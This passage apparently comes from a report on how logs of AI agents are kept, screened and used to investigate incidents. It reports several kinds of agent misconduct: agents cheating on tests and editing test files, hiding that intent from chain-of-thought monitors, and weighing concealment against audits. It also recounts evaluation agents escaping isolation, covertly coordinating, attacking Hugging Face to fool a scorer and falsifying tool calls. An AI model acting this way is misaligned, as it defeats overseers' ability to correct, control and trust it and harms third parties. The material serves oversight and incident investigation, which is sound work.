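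Two matching records are strong evidence only if they are independent. The payment system may have a field for the refund reason, but it probably copied the text from the agent's call, so a match between the two adds no evidence. The retailer controls its harness and perhaps its payment software, but not the bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design would fail if the operators in every role colluded.

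Timestamps can be wrong too. Sharif warns that an agent that controls its own clock could produce false ones, and recommends comparing them with the times in the tools' responses. Ordinary clock errors also matter. According to the log, the supervisor approved the refund after nine seconds. If the harness recorded the start and her computer recorded the end, and their clocks differed by five seconds, she actually took either four seconds or fourteen.

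An agent's summary of its own work deserves the least trust. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could cheat on programming tasks, either by writing code that handled only special cases or by editing the test file against instructions. The researchers recorded every action and kept the record outside the agents' working environment, where the agents could not reach it. This let them check the agents' reports against what the agents had done. They concluded that an agent's own report is a weak safeguard, which matters when a company lets its agent write the first draft of an incident report.

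### Whether the recorded reasoning explains the action

The same experiment gives some reason to keep the chain of thought. The agents that cheated almost always recognised in their reasoning that they faced a conflict, and a third of them considered whether they would be caught. Someone who read only the final reports would have missed much of this.

However, reasoning that reveals one motive may leave out another. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When a hint had evidently led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of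 the time. The method is still useful, but the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, because these models are old and an agent working through a long task may need to write down more of its reasoning than a model answering a quiz question.

The retailer could use this method on the refund. In step 4 the model wrote that the customer had changed banks. This seems to be why it paid the stranger, but the model might instead tend to pay whichever account number appears last in its input, and the sentence might just be a plausible justification. The engineer could rerun the session 20 times with the stranger's email unchanged and 20 times with only the claim about changing banks removed. If the model paid the stranger in 14 of the first set and 2 of the second, the claim influenced the payment. If the figures were 14 and 13, the model's stated reasoning would be a poor explanation, and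 a fix aimed at false claims in emails would probably fail. She would need the same model version for the test, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, had one model read the chain of thought of another that was learning to program, and penalised the second model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The second model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating, and the training signal did not distinguish between the two. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed the intent. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites the result as a reason not to treat monitoring an agent's reasoning as sufficient on its own.

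The value of the logged reasoning can therefore change from one model version to the next with no change in the log's format. Suppose the retailer's supplier releases a new model whose chain of thought contains half as many alarming sentences. The new model may behave better, or its developer may have trained it in a way that discouraged such sentences. The retailer would have to compare the agent's actions before and after the update to find out. Sharif's format keeps just a hash of the reasoning, which can prove only that nobody has changed the text since it was hashed.

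### Why more audits can lead to better concealment

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent's conduct does not depend on whether anyone will check the log. In the working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) analyse what happens when it does depend on this. Their model is theoretical, and the paper contains no measurements of real agents.

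In the model, a provider sets the agent's objective, including the size of the penalties, and commits to auditing at random. The agent knows the probability of an audit and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it. That effort counts against the agent's payoff but makes an audit less likely to find the violation. There are different types of agent, so a level of auditing that deters one may not deter another.

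A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the main result arises. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, c the cost of concealing it, a the probability of an audit, s the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and F the penalty. The violation is worth

g − c − a × s × F

to the agent, and compliance is worth zero. Suppose F is 100. A violation in the open has c = 0 and s = 1. A carefully hidden one has c = 4 and s = 0.25.

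| Audit rate | Agent that gains 6 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 5% |
| 10% | Complies | Violates and conceals | 2.5% |
| 25% | Complies | Complies | No violation |

At a 5% audit rate, the agent that gains 10 expects 10 − 5 = 5 from an open violation and 6 − 1.25 = 4.75 from a hidden one, so it doesn't hide. At 10%, it expects 0 from an open violation and 3.5 from a hidden one, so it hides. Doubling the audit rate therefore deters the other agent but halves the chance of catching this one.

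The change would be easy to misread because detected violations would fall by three quarters while actual violations fell only by half. If each agent had 100 opportunities to violate, the provider would expect to catch 10 of 200 violations at the lower audit rate and 2.5 of 100 at the higher one. Gans and Holden add that an agent that continues to violate can also do more harm to third parties.

In this example, audits deter the second agent once their rate exceeds 24%, which is the agent's net gain from a hidden violation (6) divided by s × F (25). If the provider multiplied the penalty by ten, the threshold would fall to 2.4%. Penalties for human employees are limited because people have limited wealth and can refuse the job. Gans and Holden argue that a provider who writes an agent's objective does not face those limits, so rare audits with severe penalties could deter every type of agent.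 This works only if evidence of the violation survives concealment and the agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will be audited.

If the agent could give up 4 to erase the evidence completely, s would be zero and the violation would be worth 6, whatever the audit rate or the penalty. Advance knowledge of audits also weakens deterrence. If the agent could give up 1 to find out whether there would be an audit, and violated only when there was none, it would expect to gain 10 × (1 − a) − 1. The provider would then have to audit at least 90% of tasks to deter it, and a larger penalty would not reduce that figure.

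Gans and Holden's other remedy is to make violations less attractive. They suggest giving agents credit for stopping, because on a task with no authorised solution, an agent that gets no such credit and can lose only the task's reward has no reason to stop. They apply their analysis to the Hugging Face attack and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. They attribute the failures to the penalty, which could take away no more than the credit for the task, and to the grader, which was worth investigating because OpenAI had fixed it in advance.

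*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by modeling a large population of agents. The more the agents believe that there is a check on how they obtained their answers, the stronger their incentive to alter any evidence they can reach. In that model, the attack would not have been prevented if OpenAI's grader had performed the check the agents already expected, and if the agents could have reached the records, the check would have given them a reason to succeed in altering those records.

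Both results depend on agents weighing gains against penalties roughly as they do in the equations. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into an objective may not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may lose nothing through concealment if it uses the provider's resources. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the paper for discussion without peer review.

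A company like the retailer also has fewer options than the provider in the model, because it rents its AI model and cannot set penalties in training. It can still store the log where the agent cannot access it, limit the agent's tools, and choose which sessions to audit only after they have ended, so that there is no audit schedule for the agent to discover.

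## How people and software read large volumes of logs

The retailer learned of the 3 March refund because a customer complained. If its agent handles a million sessions a year, some other sessions probably went wrong without anyone noticing, and no team could read that many transcripts to find them. Companies therefore use software to choose which sessions people read, so reviewers don't see problems in the sessions it fails to select.

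### From the full log to a verdict

The guide by Dubois and colleagues describes the review process for researchers who test AI systems, but most of it also applies to a company's own logs. The process starts with a question that someone can answer from the text. "Did the agent misbehave?" is too vague, but reviewers would have caught the 3 March payment by asking "Did the agent send a refund to an account that isn't in the order data?"

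The reviewer then selects sessions. A random sample shows how common a fault is, if the fault is frequent enough to appear in it. For rarer faults, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at sessions that hit errors or limits, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. They also advise reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything.

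Either a rule or a model can then screen the rest. A rule that compares the refund account with the order takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it finds only what its author anticipated. A model can use a written description of a fault to find it even when the wording varies. Researchers often call a model used this way a judge.

Dubois and colleagues tried both keyword search and a model on transcripts from agents that had scored unexpectedly badly in hacking exercises. Some agents had refused to do parts of the work, so the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used other words. They then gave a model definitions of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and it correctly labelled 99% of the transcripts in a test set. Although refusals are easier to recognise than most faults, the researchers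 still had to widen a definition when they checked the results and found agents that had quit by claiming the exercise was unsolvable.

Judges sometimes report text that isn't in the transcript, so the guide recommends making them cite the passage they rely on. They also overlook things in long inputs, which is a reason to split long transcripts into pieces.

An automated screen may flag the same fault hundreds of times. Software can group similar flags so that a person reads a few from each group. The reviewer should record the verdict, the reasons for it and the version of the screen that raised the flag. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether flags became rarer because the agent improved or because someone edited the screen.

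Finally, the team measures the screen's errors by having people label sessions that weren't used to tune it, including some that it passed. Ideally, these people don't see the screen's verdicts. The team has to repeat this whenever it changes the model behind the screen.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful. The chance that n random sessions contain no harmful one is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must fall to 0.05:

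n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The reviewer must therefore read about 30,000 sessions. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, and she should expect to find about three harmful sessions. The number of sessions to read is roughly 3 divided by the rate of harmful sessions. Similarly, dividing 3 by the number of sessions read gives a rough upper limit on the rate when none are harmful, so an auditor who reads 300 of the retailer's sessions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are harmful.

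A screen reduces the reading. Of a million sessions, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are not. If the screen catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces:

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 correct flags
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

That makes 10,089 flags, of which 1 in 112 is real. The review workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, because halving that rate would remove about 5,000 flags, while catching every real case would add only ten.

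A second, slower screen that reads each flagged session in full can remove many of the false alarms. For example, it might keep 90% of the harmful sessions and only 5% of the harmless ones.

| Screening | Sessions for a person to read | Harmful sessions among them | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 |
| One screen | 10,089 | 90 | 10 |
| Two screens, second keeps 5% of false alarms | 581 | 81 | 19 |
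| Two screens, second keeps 50% of false alarms | 5,081 | 81 | 19 |

With the 5% rate, about one remaining flag in seven is real, but the company now misses 19 harmful sessions instead of 10. If both screens used the same model and the same definition, the second would wrongly flag many of the same harmless sessions as the first, and the results might look like the last row. A check against the bank's records is more likely to make different mistakes.

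It is hard to measure how many harmful sessions a screen misses. The first screen passed 989,911 sessions, ten of them harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 256,000 of the passed sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful session. It takes much less work to plant known faults in copies of good sessions and count how many the screen flags.

### Detecting that something went wrong

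Planted faults can make a judge look better than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk in which software inserted faults into correct runs, so the correct label for each of the 400 sessions was known. For four types of fault, a mid-sized model acting as the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty sessions after reading only the customer's request and the final reply. But those faults didn't change the reply, so the model read the same text as it did for the correct runs, and it flagged the correct runs just as often.

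Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. The difference was zero for this judge. It rose to 0.69 when the judge could read every step but was told to assess only the reply, and to 1.00, the maximum, when it was told to check each step. The retailer would have the same problem with a judge that read only final replies, because the message telling the customer her refund was on its way looked normal.

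*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar result for medical agents. Ghafouri planted clinical errors in the agents' work on patient records and tested six judges on the 416 faulty runs this produced. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. At that rate, a million correct sessions would produce about 560,000 false alarms. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing wrongly reported clinical values, possibly because a fluent justification makes a wrong number look right.

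The judges did far better when combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record. Together they detected 97% of the planted errors. The test's original grader had accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. The refund agent's equivalent of the patient record is the payment card on the order.

Planted faults may be easier to find than the ones that arise in ordinary use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with people who had read every transcript in a test of a deployed ordering agent for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The judge missed most of the problems. Its misses followed a pattern, so reading more sessions of the same kind would not have made up for them.

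### Finding the step that went wrong

An engineer who knows that a session failed still has to find out where. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents either researching questions from a test called GAIA or repairing code in tasks from SWE-bench. Each model read a whole trace and reported the location and type of every error. The best of the eight models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the code traces for getting both right. Length was part of the difficulty, as the code traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the models could not take in the full input.

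In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, a newer model, still scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when given whole traces. The scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8% when the researchers had the same model assess each step separately and added some checks on the whole run. They work for Deepchecks, which developed the method, so independent replication would be useful. The scores also count only the share of reported errors that matched an annotator's, so a judge could do well by reporting a few obvious errors and missing the rest.

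Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a narrower task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using their Who&When collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The judge had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund session, the decisive step is step 4, where the model accepted the stranger's claim. The supervisor could also have stopped the payment by refusing it, but only at a later step.

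GPT-4o identified the agent that caused the failure in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the step that caused the failure when it read the log one step at a time, but even then it was right in only 14.2% of cases, against about 12% for a random guess. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, its accuracy was close to zero. The verdicts were more useful when added up across all the runs of one system, because every method then correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A team could use such totals to decide which agent to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the verdict on any single run.

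Step accuracy has improved since then. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards and forwards along the dependencies between steps and outperforms the strongest single model it was compared with. A larger model alone may not help much, since *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from size.

| Test | Judge | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
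|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL: right place and type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.4, whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.4, step by step (Madvil and colleagues) | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| Who&When: right step | GPT-4o, step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| Who&When | *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The two tests measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table, already has successors that may do better.

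The human labels are also open to dispute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 95 published failures and found that the fault often began before the step that human annotators had called decisive. AI tools helped with that re-examination, so its corrections are not definitive. Who&When Pro, a newer collection that *ReCast* (2026) uses, avoids this dispute because the cause of every failure is known. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. However, inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

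### Why a final score is not enough

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that a company can't reliably judge an agent by its results alone, even in a controlled test. Some agents in hacking tests found the answers in online write-ups, which inflated their scores. In another test, a scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Agents can also cause harm that their scores don't show, as when they refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

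The paper's main case is τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, used two models to assess whether the agent was at fault, and checked each task by hand. They found 25 flawed tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

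The score is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks, the average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, and a company that relied on the original score would have thought the agents far less dependable than they were.

The logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the score. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to a retailer choosing a model to handle refunds.

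The paper argues that building better tests is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. It also argues that success by an unexpected route can be misleading, because a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may fail or do damage outside the test.

The remaining objection, which matters most for deployed agents, is that the models that read the logs also make mistakes and that long transcripts are expensive to process. The paper argues that looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. The results on judges only partly support this. Judges did well when they had a specific question and checked each step, but badly when they had to find an unspecified error in a whole trace.

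### Search tools and summaries of usage

The airline study used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. A reviewer describes a behaviour in ordinary language, a model looks for it in every transcript, and the tool groups the matches for review. Such searches can reveal faults in the agent's environment as well as in its behaviour. Transluce's researchers improved results in one hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

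Inspect Scout, the open-source library that Dubois and colleagues used for their refusal example, is closer to a programmer's toolkit. It puts transcripts in a database, runs keyword or model screens over them, and compares the screen's labels with a person's. With either tool, someone usually ends up reading customers' messages.

Anthropic designed Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, so that analysts could avoid reading most conversations. A model first summarises each conversation with instructions to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that are too small and checks the rest for identifying information. An analyst sees the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations. In a 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that experienced users of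 its coding agent more often let it run without approving each action than new users did, but also interrupted it more often.

This approach suits questions about common behaviour. It could show the retailer that many customers ask to change their bank details before a refund. It would probably not reveal the stranger's email, because a group containing one session would fall below the minimum size that protects customers' privacy. A company that relies on summaries therefore still needs a separate screen for rare events, such as a single attack.

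### What human reviewers can manage

Careful reading is slow. The TRAIL annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The three experts who labelled the Who&When failures spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their verdicts. They also knew that every run had failed, which a reviewer of live sessions would not know. At half an hour each, the 10,089 flags left after one screen would take more than 5,000 hours to review, and the 581 left after a second screen would take about 290.

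Careful reviewers also disagree with one another. A team at Amazon separately checked the 50 airline tasks and reached the same verdict as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* on 41 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the paper's verdicts on 40 tasks and GPT-5 on 36, but the models' first verdicts may have influenced the researchers, who made their manual checks afterwards. The models also raised more false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and the researchers agreed with 23 of the flags.

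A reviewer who sees the software's assessment first may accept it because the software is usually right. If most flags are false alarms, she may get used to dismissing them. Rarity also makes problems easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching simulated baggage images missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one.

Of the 581 flags, 500 are false, so a tired reviewer who dismissed them all without reading would be right 86% of the time but miss every harmful session. Her overall accuracy therefore would not reveal the problem. The company can hide the screen's verdict from her, mix in some unflagged sessions, and plant known harmful ones. Comparing how many planted sessions she catches early and late in a shift would show whether fatigue is affecting her. The company would need to plant a fair number, because if she caught 30 out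 of 30, it could be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about one in ten.

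## How logs are used to investigate incidents

After a complaint or an automated screen flags a session, investigators have to establish what happened, why, and how far the damage spread. The evidence is often split among several organisations.

The retailer's engineer should begin on 9 April by preserving the remaining evidence. She should suspend automatic deletion, copy the order file, the stranger's email and the 3 March log with its hashes, and save the instructions, settings and harness version that were in use. She needs to do this before anyone repairs the agent, because a repair may overwrite the set-up that failed.

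Next, the investigator converts the timestamps from the harness, the supervisor's computer and the payment system to a single clock, and matches the events with records that the retailer doesn't control. These include the bank's entry, the customer's own statement and the customer's sent mail, which would show that she never wrote about changing banks.

An explanation is worth testing only if it predicts something else in the records. If the stranger was targeting the retailer, his account number may appear in other orders. If a recent update removed the account number from the supervisor's screen, approvals from before the update should show it. The engineer's report should list the questions that remain unanswered, such as whether the supervisor would have refused the payment if she had seen the account number.

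These steps become much harder when there are hundreds of agents and the company that runs them doesn't know they have attacked anyone. Both were true in the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### The agents and the test

OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity.

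OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents used the server to leave each other messages, and later found ways to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### Three warnings

OpenAI's report describes three occasions before the attack on which its staff noticed part of the problem.

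| Date | What staff found | Who found it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | An internal team | OpenAI describes no decision |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board | Responders, after an alert from a security monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
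| 5 July | An unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control of the package server | Incident responders, after the server failed and a second alert | Take the server offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |

Over two days starting on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the weak points it had found, removed a credential that the agents shared, and told the server's developer about the flaw. It restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board.

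The staff had treated the event as a server fault. They had closed one route, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had already found a message board and linked it to an evaluation. Evidently, the people who decided to restart the tests were not told about this finding, or were not told clearly why it was important.

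An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what the test involves, so it may not have been obvious to the people on call, from one alert, whether the agent was trying hard at the task or breaking the rules. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The three cases also differ in a way that matters for designing a review process. On 27 June, people read the logs almost as soon as they were recorded. A tool raised the alert, and people investigated it and identified the cause. Quicker review would not have changed the outcome, because the failure was in the decision that followed.

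### How the two companies found the same incident

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion from its own records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that a language model separates real security signals from daily noise, and that the correlation between several signals revealed the attack. The company could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who was running them.

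OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. The one-day difference changes little here, but investigators have to check the times of human actions as well as those of software.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving access rights on the package server. According to OpenAI, the flagged actions targeted its own infrastructure and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company therefore discovered the attack while investigating other activity.

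On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account on an outside service, where the agents had been storing material. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. The credentials alone made a link possible, and the other two matches made a coincidence very unlikely. These matches served the same purpose as the payment reference in the refund case, although nobody had planned for them.

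For comparison, the security company Mandiant investigated ordinary intrusions in 2025 and found that the median one went undetected for 14 days (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026). Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, and those told by outsiders took 25.

Hugging Face did much better than that. The agents first extracted data from its production systems early on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered dates from 13 July. OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to realise that its own agents were involved. The comparison somewhat overstates how well Hugging Face did, because many human intruders work slowly to avoid notice, while these agents made thousands of attempts in a few days. The intrusion also spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches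 a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some signals may not have reached one promptly.

### Reconstructing the attack from the victim's side

On 27 July Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers roughly 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact count as 17,613.

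The agents had taken over a customer's workspace at another cloud company and run the campaign from there, and most of this evidence came from logs they left in it. Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs while it was stopping the intrusion, then matched the entries with records from its own platform. The 17,613 actions are the ones it could recover, so the true number is probably higher.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A company that expects to use a hosted model for this work should find out before an incident whether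 the provider will allow it.

The raw count of actions is a poor measure of how much harm the agents did. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it made a destructive request to a cloud service. If the log had recorded the names of the requests but not their arguments, an investigator would have counted these as real attempts to destroy something.

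Hugging Face, the victim, had detailed logs but only a limited view of the attack. Its timeline describes the attacker as "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents had taken part. They probably looked like one attacker because so much of their activity passed through the same outside workspace.

The start of the timeline is uncertain. The first action Hugging Face recovered came about six hours before the time OpenAI gives for the agents first running code in that workspace. The two companies may be dating different events, because Hugging Face also counted the agents' submissions to the service there, which could have begun before any submission succeeded.

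A security vendor, the third group with evidence, had a small part of it. Its *Dead drops in public*, published by SC Media, describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools, results and stolen files. The vendor's monitoring system had catalogued 544 items in them and retrieved 510. The uploads cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, or about 8% of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours. That is too little for a full account, but investigators can use the copy to independently check what OpenAI and Hugging Face say about those hours, because neither company made it.

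| Record | Who had it | What it could show | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | What reached its systems, and when | Who ran the agents, and why |
| Logs from the outside workspace | Hugging Face recovered part | Most of the 17,613 actions | The agents' reasoning, and anything they did by another route |
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | Reasoning and tool calls | Times of individual actions, and some missing passages |
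| Message board | OpenAI | How agents divided the work | Messages they sent elsewhere |
| Files in two public repositories | A security vendor | Tools and stolen files from one night | The rest of the campaign |

Investigators often struggle to establish which data an intruder took. IBM's *They stole… what?* explains that operating systems often do not record access to individual files by default, because copying tens of thousands of files could create as many log entries. Investigators may therefore know how much data left a system without knowing what it was. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. By 27 July, it had reported that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one. OpenAI's report partly corroborates this, since it describes agents downloading private files from the related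 test.

### What the transcripts added

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, and they describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

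The researchers had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were file fragments, and the researchers reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

They estimated from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents tried to.

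The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The commands alone could not have revealed this, because an agent looking for solutions would open many of the same files as one looking for the scorer's code.

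Their evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. A model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The researchers say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the labels closely. Hugging Face's explanation was probably incomplete rather than wrong.

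Another explanation is that impossible tasks pushed the agents into cheating. OpenAI checked its records and found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly supports the explanation, but OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Because an agent with an unsolvable task tends to keep working, the records don't cleanly separate the effect of the task from the effect of the time.

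Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Models had at some point given correct answers to 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%. If at least 30% are impossible, no more than about 629 can be solved as intended, so models must have answered at least 70 or so in some other way. The estimate may be too high. But the researchers also understood that OpenAI's scorer, contrary to what the agents believed, did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so scores alone could not show whether models had solved the tasks as intended.

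### How complete and reliable the evidence was

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to over-represent the agents that did the most damage and miss those that only read or passed on messages. After the researchers raised this problem, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

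The researchers then checked one record against the other by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this, they believe that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, a sample of that size could have missed a gap of up to about 3%. Most transcripts also lacked short passages, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted, so the researchers estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the board activity. All times for individual actions were missing, so they had to estimate them.

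At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls. The cases found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. The researchers looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, so an investigator could still compare what an agent wrote with the actions recorded in the log.

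OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues write that the transcripts they received contained outputs that agents had altered. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy, stored where the agents could not reach it. A company that gives investigators a copy that agents can alter is giving them weaker evidence.

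Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other copies of itself. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only some of it. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time. They also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made their account too charitable.

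GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The researchers say they did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. A different developer's model, used to review at least a sample of the transcripts, might have missed different things, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential data with a competitor or run the outside model itself.

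Some misunderstandings lasted until late in the investigation. Until their last visit, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, meant a stage of a joint project. They then learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

### The terms of the investigation

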